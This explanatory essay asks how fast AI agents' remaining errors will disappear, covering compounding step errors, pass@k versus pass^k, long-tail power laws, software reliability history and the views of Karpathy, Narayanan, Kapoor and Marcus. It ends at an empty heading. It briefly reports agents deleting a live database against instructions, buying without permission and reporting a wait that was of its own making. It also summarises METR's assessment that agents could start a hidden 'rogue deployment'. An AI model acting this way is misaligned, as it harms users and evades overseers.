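# Will AI agents become reliable quickly, or will their last errors persist for years?

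## What reliability means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. The best agents now finish software projects that would take a human expert days, but they can fail at a task they completed on the previous attempt. Reliability means how dependably an agent does a task it is capable of doing, across repeated runs and small changes in conditions. It differs from capability because an agent that can do almost anything on a good run may still be a poor choice for work that nobody will check. People disagree about how fast the remaining failures will disappear, and the answer depends on a few measures and some simple arithmetic.

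### How a run proceeds

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in detail. The agent starts with a goal and a first observation, such as a screenshot. It reasons about what to do, takes an action (a click, a command, a database query), receives a new observation, and chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far. The loop repeats until the agent stops or something stops it.

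In a customer service test from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a second language model plays a customer who wants to change a basic economy flight. The agent has to look up the booking, find that the airline's policy forbids the change, refuse, and offer to cancel and rebook instead. A program then compares the final state of the airline's database with the one correct state. A program like this, which automatically checks whether an attempt succeeded, is called a verifier. It doesn't rely on the agent's own account because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

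The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and the failure rate is the share that fail. Engineers count high success rates in "nines": 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine in ten failures, just as going from 90% to 99% does, although it raises the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points instead of 9.

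An agent's average success rate doesn't fully describe its reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to also assess whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with a reworded instruction or a broken tool, whether its stated confidence predicts its success, and how bad its failures are. If an agent always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, its owner can learn which ones and stop assigning them to it. An agent that fails at random one time in ten has the same success rate but is much harder to manage, because its owner can't tell in advance which tasks it will fail.

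### How errors compound

A small failure rate per step becomes a large one over a long task. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, and every step must succeed, then the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that at 99% per step, the chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps. Nikhil Mungel works out the ten-step case in a guest article for VentureBeat, and the figures for longer tasks in the table follow from the same formula.

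| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent needs about a tenth of the error rate at each step, such as 0.1% instead of 1%, to have the same overall chance of success on a task ten times as long. If its error rate per step falls tenfold and its users respond by giving it tasks ten times as long, it will therefore seem to them about as unreliable as before.

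In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord applied the same idea to time instead of steps. He supposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failing for every minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of the task then squares the success rate, and beyond 99% each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) cuts the feasible length by a factor of ten. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human one hour would reach 99% only on tasks that take a human less than a minute.

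That model fitted the data of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reasonably well. But Ord abandoned it in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk of failure per minute falls as a task proceeds. The curves may not show a real decline, though, because Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same pattern. The formula is therefore best treated as a baseline for studying how real agents depart from it.

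### What the formula leaves out

Above all, it treats every error as fatal, but agents can notice and repair mistakes, for example by deleting text they typed into the wrong box. Duan and colleagues examined 1,259 recorded runs on web and desktop tasks and found 1,403 errors, of which the agents repaired 725 without help. Half of the repairs on desktop tasks took two steps or fewer. On those tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, repaired 66%. The gap was similar when Duan and colleagues compared the two models on the same tasks. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small open model, Qwen3-8B, repaired about 19% of its faulty steps, though on different tasks.

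Repairing errors helps little unless the agent repairs all of them. In runs that contained errors, agents completed the task 60% of the time when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired only some, and 21% when they repaired none. Part of that difference probably reflects the tasks, since easy tasks are likely to produce errors that are easy to fix. But a single unrepaired error can also make a run fail.

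Wang and colleagues use a toy model to show how much repair can matter. At each step, a healthy run has a 3% chance of going wrong, and a run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a run that has gone wrong also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive, even though healthy runs go wrong just as often. Agents can therefore become more reliable by making fewer errors or by recovering from more of them, and a forecast that looks only at how often they make errors will miss the second kind of improvement.

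One error can also make another more likely, so agents can fail more often than the formula predicts. In one set of repeated runs that Wang and colleagues cite, a tool call was 23 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous call had been. They also describe a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

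Agents in failed runs often overlook their mistakes in this way. Of 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, 72% contained evidence of the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out every run that an agent rescued, so we can infer little from it about how often agents overlook their mistakes in general.

Finally, developers can design a system to improve its odds of completing a long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that breaks a task into the smallest possible pieces, gives each piece to a separate agent, and corrects errors along the way. Without correction, a system that gets each step right 99.99% of the time would have almost no chance of completing a million steps without an error. Few jobs divide so neatly, but the result shows that small error rates don't inevitably compound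 into failure.

### At least one success, or success every time

Evaluators use two measures that move in opposite directions as the number of attempts, *k*, increases. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a programmer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues proposed it for jobs like customer service, where a company wants every customer with the same request to get the right answer.

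If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, the probability that five attempts at a task all fail is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so its pass@5 is 99.97%. The probability that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, so its pass^5 is only 33%. A seller could quote 99.97% and a disappointed customer 33% for the same agent.

That example assumes the agent is equally good at every task. Another agent might always solve four tasks in five and never solve the fifth. Its average success rate would also be 80%, but so would its pass@5 and pass^5, because repeating a task changes nothing. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. In 2024 tests by Yao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model long since overtaken, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had been equally good at every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. METR's repeated runs show the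 same pattern. According to Zhao, the runs in 83% of the sets either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

A low success rate can therefore mean that an agent cannot do some of the tasks at all, or that it can do them but not every time. Strictly speaking, only the second is a failure of reliability, and the gap between pass@k and pass^k roughly measures it, as *Claw-Eval* (2026) explains. Further training might close this gap by making the successful behaviour more common. But pass@k does not limit what training can achieve, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) states.

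### How much failure is tolerable

An agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful if checking its work is cheap and failed attempts do no damage. If an attempt costs *a*, a check costs *c*, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, a finished task costs (*a* + *c*)/*p* on average. At a 50% success rate, that is twice the cost of one attempt and check, and ten independent tries have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one success. Programming often works like this because tests can reject a bad attempt in seconds, and Willison accordingly describes coding agents as brute-force tools. Retrying helps less if checking an answer takes a person as long as producing it, and it doesn't help at all if the agent never gets the task right.

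In other work, an agent gets no second attempt. An agent that issues 10,000 refunds a day with 99% accuracy gets 100 wrong every day, and without a separate check nobody knows which. Some mistakes are far worse than a wrong refund. Rabanser and colleagues recall that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against instructions, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's permission. Retrying may also do harm. In a 2026 benchmark called UndoBench, which Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation message repeated the original action in 53% of trials, which for a payment would mean paying twice.

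In *New Paper*, an essay on the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that agents acting on their own where the stakes are high need three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%). They expect much less of an assistant whose output a person reviews. Aviation is stricter, with a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No single threshold makes an agent reliable enough for every use, so the same agent may be adequate in one office and fall far short in another.

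### Why the answer matters

Most immediately, reliability affects how soon agents can work unsupervised. As long as a person has to read everything an agent produces, that person's time limits how much work the agent can take over, however fast it is. Rabanser and colleagues suspect this is one reason the economic effects of agents have been gradual while their benchmark scores have risen sharply.

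Unreliability also limits the harm that a capable system could do on its own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside leading AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' defences, and expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* attributes this limit to a lack of strategic judgment and reliability. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists weaknesses in strategic judgment, stealth and the ability to model adversaries, so reliability is at most part of the explanation. It would matter because an agent that must stay hidden has to avoid a revealing mistake every day, which is a pass^k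 problem.

Unreliability doesn't hold back a person who can retry freely. Someone who uses agents to look for flaws in software can discard a thousand failed attempts and keep the one that works, and METR says agents are already good at finding such flaws. For this sort of misuse, the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it may be high long before agents are dependable.

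Expectations about what happens next fall broadly into two groups. Under smooth closure, the failure rate keeps falling by a steady factor each year until it is low enough for the agents' intended use. If agents went from 90% to 99% reliability in one year, for example, they would reach 99.9% the next. Under a persistent tail, each further tenfold cut in the failure rate takes much longer than the last, or the rate stops falling altogether, because the remaining failures are of a great many rare kinds.

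## Three ways a failure rate can fall

Smooth closure and a persistent tail describe how the failure rate changes over the years. Forecasting either one requires knowing how the rate responds to effort, which is whatever developers put into improving an agent, such as trials, training data, computing power or engineers' time. Three simple models cover most of the ways people expect the rate to respond.

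With a steady factor, every extra unit of effort cuts the failure rate by the same proportion. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes this pattern when he claims that each nine takes the same amount of work. With a power law, developers have to multiply their total effort by the same factor each time to get the same proportional cut. The failure rate is proportional to *N*^(−*b*), where *N* is the total effort and *b* is a fixed exponent. With a floor, some failures remain however much effort developers add, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous or the information the agent needs doesn't exist.

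The table shows the total effort needed to reach each success rate, as a multiple of the effort needed for 90%. In the last column, 0.5% of attempts fail whatever the developers do, and each unit of effort cuts the other failures tenfold.

| Success rate | Steady factor | Power law, *b* = 1/2 | Power law, *b* = 1/3 | Floor at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.3 |
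| 99.9% | 3 | 10,000 | 1 million | never |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 million | 1 billion | never |

### The same data on different charts

Suppose an agent's failure rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% at even intervals. On a linear chart, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the second drop looks much smaller than the first and progress seems to stall just as the agent gets good. On a logarithmic chart, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the three rates lie on a straight line. Two people can therefore read the same data correctly and still disagree about whether progress has slowed.

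A floor is also hard to see on a linear chart. If the chart is ten centimetres tall and runs from 0% to 100%, a floor at 0.5% sits half a millimetre above zero. With the failure rate on a logarithmic axis, the curve visibly flattens.

A power law also curves if only the failure axis is logarithmic, because each additional nine of reliability takes much more effort than the last. It becomes a straight line when the effort axis is logarithmic too, which can make progress look steady even though the effort required is growing rapidly. Ord gives an example in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). A chart of puzzle scores for OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, both since overtaken, had a logarithmic cost axis, and many people saw o3's higher scores as a leap. But the most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much computing as the cheapest version of o1, and cost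 about $3,000 to run on a task that an untrained person would do for $3.

How fast a failure rate falls under a power law depends on the exponent, so a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes isn't reassuring until its slope is known. Ord told the podcast 80,000 Hours that, for one measure of AI models' error, each halving had taken a million times as much computing. That implies an exponent of about 0.05, at which cutting the error tenfold, or adding a nine, would take roughly 10²⁰ times as much. An agent's failure rate is a different quantity and may fall far faster.

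The line does not have to continue, either. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes the usual learning curve as a plateau, then a power law, then a floor. The exponent applies only to the power-law stretch, and a new training method or a new kind of task can change both the exponent and the floor.

### How a long tail produces a power law

If failures come in a great many types, most of them rare, that is enough to make returns diminish, even when developers work just as well as before. Hutter (2021) works this out in *Learning Curve Theory* with what he calls the simplest possible toy model.

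Suppose that each trial presents one situation that the agent will get wrong until its developers have seen it, and that they fix each type the first time it comes up. Rank the types from the commonest to the rarest, and let type *i* occur with probability *p*ᵢ proportional to *i*^(−*a*). The exponent *a* has to be greater than 1, or the probabilities would add up to infinity. Type *i* is still unseen after *N* trials with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*N*, so the chance that the next trial brings an unseen type is

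*U*(*N*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*N*.

A type has probably turned up by now if its expected number of appearances, *Np*ᵢ, is above one. Ignoring constants, that covers the types ranked up to about *N*^(1/*a*). What remains is the combined probability of everything rarer. Adding up *i*^(−*a*) from rank *r* onwards gives approximately *r*^(−(*a*−1)), again ignoring constants. If we put *r* = *N*^(1/*a*), the unseen share falls as

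*U*(*N*) ∝ *N*^(−(1 − 1/*a*)).

With *a* = 2, the exponent is 1/2, so each additional nine of reliability takes about 100 times as many trials. Ten thousand trials expose roughly the 100 most common types and leave a failure rate of around 1%. Reaching 0.1% requires exposing roughly the 1,000 most common types, which takes a million trials. With *a* = 1.5, where rare types make up more of the total, the exponent is 1/3 and each nine takes about 1,000 times as many trials.

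A thinner tail of rare faults helps only up to a point. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes that each software fault is rarer than the last by a constant factor, a pattern it traces to a NASA study. In Hutter's model, even that pattern gives a failure rate proportional to 1/*N*, so each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as many trials. For the failure rate to fall by a steady factor with each trial, the number of fault types must be finite. If there are *m* equally common types, the unseen share falls as *e*^(−*N*/*m*), and each additional nine takes about 2.3*m* more trials, however many nines the agent already has.

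Any real list may also be finite, in which case the error eventually falls faster than a power law. Hutter saw this with a program that had to see each word in a book once before it could classify that word. Its error followed a rough power law for a while, then dropped below it as new words ran out. For agents, the practical question is whether the list of failure types runs out before or after they reach the reliability people need.

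The model also counts every failure equally. Zhao and Ren separate how often a type of failure occurs from how much it contributes to total error. If rarer failures do more damage each time, contribution falls more slowly than frequency. For example, if frequency falls as *i*^(−2) but contribution falls only as *i*^(−1.5), the exponent drops from 1/2 to 1/4, and a tenfold cut in total damage takes 10,000 times as many trials. If rarer failures are milder, total damage falls faster than the number of failures.

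Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same arithmetic in real data, though their models were retrying problems rather than learning. Small language models attempted each of 128 mathematics problems many times. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially, as it must if attempts are independent. Averaged over all the problems, it fell only as a power law, because a few problems with tiny success rates accounted for most of the remaining failures. They also proved that the average follows a power law only when the success rates of the hardest problems cluster near zero in a particular way, so it is not inevitable.

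Hutter calls the toy model "totally unrealistic" for deep learning, but believes it captures a true reason for the power laws that researchers observe. Its learner only memorises, so it learns nothing about one type of case from seeing another. A language model generalises, and training it to check a booking before cancelling might remove hundreds of rare failures that nobody has seen yet. This is the best reason to doubt that agents need 100 times as much data for each extra nine of reliability. But the toy model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that one sighting is enough for a perfect fix, and real fixes sometimes fail or break something else.

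### What software engineers found

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1984, Adams examined the fault records of large IBM systems (*IBM Journal of Research and Development*). *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that about a third of the faults he studied each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single customer could ignore such a fault, but a company with 5,000 machines in the field would hear about it roughly once a year. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance came from a small number that caused errors often and turned up early. For most of the others, a typical customer did better to wait until the fault caused trouble, partly because a fix could introduce new errors.

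Littlewood and Strigini give an example from the testing of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 units of time and its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units and the estimate had risen to 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. That fits a power law with an exponent of about 0.53, close to the long tail with *a* = 2, and at that pace adding a nine would take about 80 times as much testing. This is one program and one statistical model, but Littlewood and Strigini say they consistently saw diminishing returns in their work. Returns diminish for the same reason as in the toy model, which is that testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so each later fix lowers the failure rate by less.

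If the number of faults is finite, there is a limit to how slowly the failure rate can fall. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) gives a bound due to Bishop. A fault that causes failures at rate *λ* remains after *t* hours of use with probability *e*^(−*λt*), so on average it still adds *λe*^(−*λt*) to the failure rate. Faults that cause frequent failures have probably gone by then, and very rare ones add little, so the largest contribution comes from a fault with *λ* = 1/*t*, which adds 1/(*et*). A program that began with *m* faults therefore fails at a rate of at most *m*/(*et*). After a million hours, a program that started with 1,000 faults should fail no more than once in about 2,700 hours on average.

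Brady, Anderson and Ball argue in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* that large programs tend to improve about as slowly as such a bound allows, with the failure rate falling as 1/*t* over a wide range even though each bug's chance of survival falls exponentially. They also say that when a team has tested a program until it rarely fails, a new tester often finds important bugs quite quickly, because different people use a program differently. The trials in all these formulas are evidence only about the kind of use that produced them, so an agent that has reached 99.9% on one company's requests may drop well below that on another's.

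### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Developers don't need to know the shape of the tail to estimate how much of it remains. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method for a similar problem in codebreaking. If *N* trials have produced some types exactly once, the chance that the next trial brings a new type is approximately

(number of types seen exactly once) / *N*.

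The reason is that if you remove one trial from the record, its type is missing from the rest exactly when that type occurred only once. The share of trials whose type occurred only once therefore estimates how often a new trial will produce a type not seen before. If a company logs 10,000 agent runs and finds 40 failure types that occurred once each, the next run has about a 0.4% chance of failing in a new way. Failures the company has seen but not fixed add to that risk.

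*STADS* (2018) applies the method to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on millions of altered inputs to find out what breaks it. In one run on an image-processing library, the "types" were the paths an input could take through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the chance had fallen to 0.8 in a million. Doubling the inputs cut the chance about ninefold, whereas a power law with exponent 1/2 would have cut it by less than a third. By then the tool had found an estimated 98% of the paths it could ever reach, so few were left to find.

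The time since the last surprise is a much worse guide. At 24 hours, the latest new path had been found 31 seconds earlier, but the estimated wait for another was 15 minutes. At other points in the same run, estimates based on the latest gap varied by up to four orders of magnitude. A quiet week or a sudden embarrassing failure is similarly weak evidence of an agent's reliability.

### Proving high reliability is harder than reaching it

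Littlewood and Strigini show that if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, an observer who had no prior opinion about it should give it a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of surviving *s* more hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the odds of another 1,000 are even. Aviation demands figures in the range of a billion hours, and an even chance of running that long without failure would require a billion failure-free hours first, or about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, an agent that has completed 1,000 attempts without a mistake still has about a 0.1% chance of failing on the next one.

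Other evidence, such as a developer's good record, raises confidence less than one might hope. In one example, an observer can conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a program will probably run for a million hours only by more or less believing it from the start. The program may still be reliable, but this limits what anyone can know before release. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990, and years of use in many copies showed that they had met it.

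Agents are easier to test in bulk than aircraft because a company can run thousands of copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. They add that the doubt is then about whether the tests are judged correctly. For agents, the verifier does the judging, and if it wrongly passes a tenth of failed runs, the measured failure rate can stay too low however many runs it scores.

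### Effort and calendar time

A forecast in years also requires an estimate of how fast effort grows. In early 2025 Forethought's essay, drawing on figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance was falling about fourfold a year (a factor of 3 from better algorithms multiplied by 1.4 from cheaper computing). On those figures, a developer's effective inputs grow about fourfold a year on a fixed budget, and faster on a growing one.

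Suppose that inputs grow fourfold a year and that the failure rate falls as inputs^(−1/2). The rate then halves every year, which adds a nine every 3.3 years. If it falls as inputs^(−1/3), a nine takes 5 years. In both cases the failure rate falls by a constant factor each year, so it forms a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis against the date. This is smooth closure, even though each nine requires 100 or 1,000 times the inputs of the last.

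Suppose the inputs are trials, *b* = 1/2, and the yearly number of trials quadruples each year for many years, then stops rising. The total so far is about four-thirds of the latest year's trials, and it must grow 100-fold to reach the next nine. At a constant yearly number, that would take 132 years. The tail has the same shape before and after the change, so a long record of smooth improvement can't rule out a stall. In the steady-factor model, by contrast, constant effort is enough to stay on trend, and fourfold yearly growth would make the nines come faster and faster.

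People who cite endless rare failures and people who cite a straight trend may therefore be describing the same process, and disagreeing only about whether its inputs can keep growing. Those inputs can also grow at different rates. Computing power can quadruple in a year while the number of unusual customer requests an agent has encountered does not. Developers can fill the gap with simulated tasks, but these expose a rare failure only if the simulation includes the circumstances that cause it.

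### Whether progress has a natural scale

Some critics object that talk of smooth progress in AI means little, because capability has no natural unit. Ten degrees Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but a pupil who gets six questions right isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. A test may rank AI models correctly without measuring the gaps between them, and stretching or squeezing parts of the scale can turn a steady rise into a surge or a stall.

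Two popular measures show the difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen in fairly straight lines. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, has risen exponentially. But the logarithm of the time horizon tracks the index closely, so the two charts largely show the same trend on different scales. Treating the horizon as a direct measure of capability also gives strange results. At a 50% success rate, it rose from 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, so that one update would count as a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI.

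The failure rate avoids much of this trouble because it has a true zero, and halving it halves the number of wrong refunds. For a fixed set of tasks, there is a factual answer to whether each additional nine of reliability takes longer to reach than the last.

The objection applies again when forecasters convert a capability score into a failure rate. The Epoch index models success with a logistic curve, an S-shape that flattens towards 100%, and METR fits a curve of the same family to estimate its horizons at high success rates. Near the top of a logistic curve, each equal gain in ability cuts the failure rate by the same factor, so a steadily rising index would imply that nines of reliability arrive at a steady rate. But that result depends on the choice of curve. Other S-shapes can fit the middle of the data about as well, and if the curve approached 100% more slowly, the same steady rise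 would imply that each nine takes longer to arrive than the last.

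## The view that the last errors will take years

The best-known statement of this view comes from Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. Many people in the industry had called 2025 the year of agents. In October 2025, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would be more accurate to speak of the decade of agents (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*).

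Karpathy had a demanding definition of an agent in mind, something like "an employee or an intern that you would hire". He said nobody was hiring Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex in place of a person because "they just don't work". In his view, they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well, and couldn't remember what people told them. Willison (2025), who defines agents much more loosely, had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before he read the interview, and he attributed the disagreement to the definition.

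The ten-year estimate was a rough judgment. When Patel asked why it wouldn't be one year or fifty, Karpathy said the problems were tractable but difficult, that he had watched people make predictions about AI for about 15 years, and that on average it "just feels like a decade". The estimate covers abilities that agents lacked altogether as well as errors in tasks they could already do. According to Fortune (2025), he called his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions, though he told Patel he was optimistic about the technology.

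### The march of nines

Karpathy bases his expectation of slow progress on self-driving cars. In about 2014, a friend took him for a ride around Palo Alto in an early car from Waymo, the driverless taxi company. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was nearly ready. He now says that some tasks have a "very large demo-to-product gap", especially where failure has serious consequences. Unlike a demo, a product has to work in conditions its developers didn't choose, and they keep finding "pockets of behavior that need patching".

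He calls closing this gap a march of nines. A demo that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He said the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

This is the steady-factor model, so a team working at a constant pace would add nines at regular intervals, and errors would fall steadily rather than leave a persistent tail. Karpathy's pessimism therefore depends on how much work each nine takes and how fast anyone can do it.

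His Tesla figures come to 20 to 30 months per nine. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time needs two to four more nines to reach the 99.9% to 99.999% that Rabanser and colleagues suggest for unsupervised high-stakes work. That would take three to ten years at Tesla's pace, or one to two years at one nine every six months.

The Tesla experience is also weak evidence that each nine takes the same amount of work. Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines there had been, and growing data and computing power could have hidden the fact that each nine took more work than the last.

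One of Patel's objections to the comparison with cars was that driving has an unusually high standard, since a human driver makes a mistake only about once every seven years. Karpathy replied that serious software has a similar standard, because one security flaw can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. An agent also writes code continuously, so it would produce seven years' worth of a programmer's output, and cause its first disaster, much sooner than a person would.

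Patel also suggested that language models already have the perception and common sense that driving teams spent years building. Taking an agent into a new line of work might then be like taking a finished driverless car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that models already have this much, and added that software engineering is broader than driving. But he accepted that another copy of a model costs far less than another car, and that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". This is a large concession, because if developers can run, test and correct thousands of copies at once, they can do the work for each nine of reliability much faster than a carmaker can.

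### Reliability as a separate engineering problem

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that more capable agents won't automatically be reliable. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan said that his group was trying to measure reliability "as a separate dimension from capability". In his experience, tools that write research reports were more useful than shopping agents, because shopping agents take costly actions in the real world. In *Building and evaluating AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor (2025) argued that developers have to engineer for dependable performance and shouldn't mistake occasional success for it.

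They argue that raising an agent's average score through training may leave it just as unpredictable on the tasks it still gets wrong, and may even make some things worse. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models sometimes vary more from run to run, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a task. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily.

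Rabanser and colleagues therefore want developers to work on reliability directly. Agents should detect when they are likely to fail and report it. More speculatively, an agent could try different strategies during development and then follow one consistent plan once deployed. Companies could also set a minimum level of reliability before release, as aviation regulators do. The "gazillion-dollar question", they say, is whether general methods such as reinforcement learning will make all this work unnecessary.

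They too expect each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, to be about as hard as the last. They reject a straight-line projection of their reliability scores, under which agents would be perfectly reliable within three years, because it ignores how much harder the last failures are to remove.

The two dimensions can't stay entirely separate, though, because a high enough success rate makes an agent consistent, at least on the kind of work used to measure that rate. An agent with an average success rate of 80% may have only a 33% chance of succeeding five times out of five, but at 99.9% that chance is at least 99.5%, however its failures are spread across tasks. Rabanser and colleagues accept that success rates this high would make reliability "a non-issue", but don't think agents based on language models are on track to reach them. They also designed their metrics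 so that better accuracy wouldn't automatically raise the scores, so an agent's failure rate could fall quickly while its scores improve slowly.

### What a 50% success rate leaves open

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objects to the evidence that optimists cite most, METR's chart of time horizons at 50% success. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached about 16 hours on the chart, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" it by outgrowing METR's tasks. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that models still had plenty of room to improve on the same tasks if the standard was 80% or 95% success. He wrote that a chart of 50% success "does not address reliable performance" and that there were no data at 95% or 99%.

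A year earlier, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had questioned the scale itself in *The latest AI scaling graph*. METR had put GPT-4's horizon at four minutes. Marcus and Davis argued that other, equally reasonable choices of question-answering and word-counting tasks could have given 30 seconds or 20 minutes. Nor could a user tell from the figure which tasks the model would fail.

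METR (2026) accepts much of the practical point. In a January note on the limits of its measure, it warns that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to an AI agent. Some are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes matter and checking is hard.

Marcus is right about what the chart can establish. But a lack of data at 99% doesn't show that progress at 99% is slow, so a forecast of slow progress needs another reason. Marcus offers one. He thinks much of the recent improvement came from tools that run and check code, which work best in programming and mathematics and may help less elsewhere. Whether the model or its tools improved matters for a forecast, because most office work has no equivalent of a test that a program can run. Marcus also compares extrapolating METR's trend to expecting a baby that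 doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling until college. That is a fair warning about exponential growth in general, but it doesn't show when this growth will slow.

### Which reasons concern the model

People who expect the last errors to take years usually give some mixture of three reasons: rare cases are numerous, mistakes have serious consequences, and organisations adapt slowly. Only the number of rare cases could make the errors themselves persist. The other two could delay the use of agents for years even if the failure rate kept falling smoothly.

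The rare cases involve the model itself as well as its tools and instructions. If developers have to fix these cases one by one, they will disappear slowly, no matter who uses the agent or what they use it for.

How much harm a mistake does depends mainly on the job. That harm determines how many nines of reliability an agent needs, but has little to do with how long each nine takes to reach. Karpathy therefore exempted "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program and accepts what the agent writes without much checking, because a bug in a weekend project does almost no harm. Developers can also make failures milder without making them rarer. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models break explicit constraints less often, although wrong charges remain common.

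Slow organisations would delay the adoption of even a flawless agent. Karpathy wondered how the law and insurers would treat agents, and what people might do to them that would be equivalent to putting a traffic cone on a Waymo. He also suspected that driverless taxis rely on more remote staff than passengers realise, so that their makers have moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them". Rabanser and colleagues likewise treat human and organisational obstacles as coming after reliability. The speed of adoption is therefore weak evidence of whether errors persist.

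### What changed in December 2025

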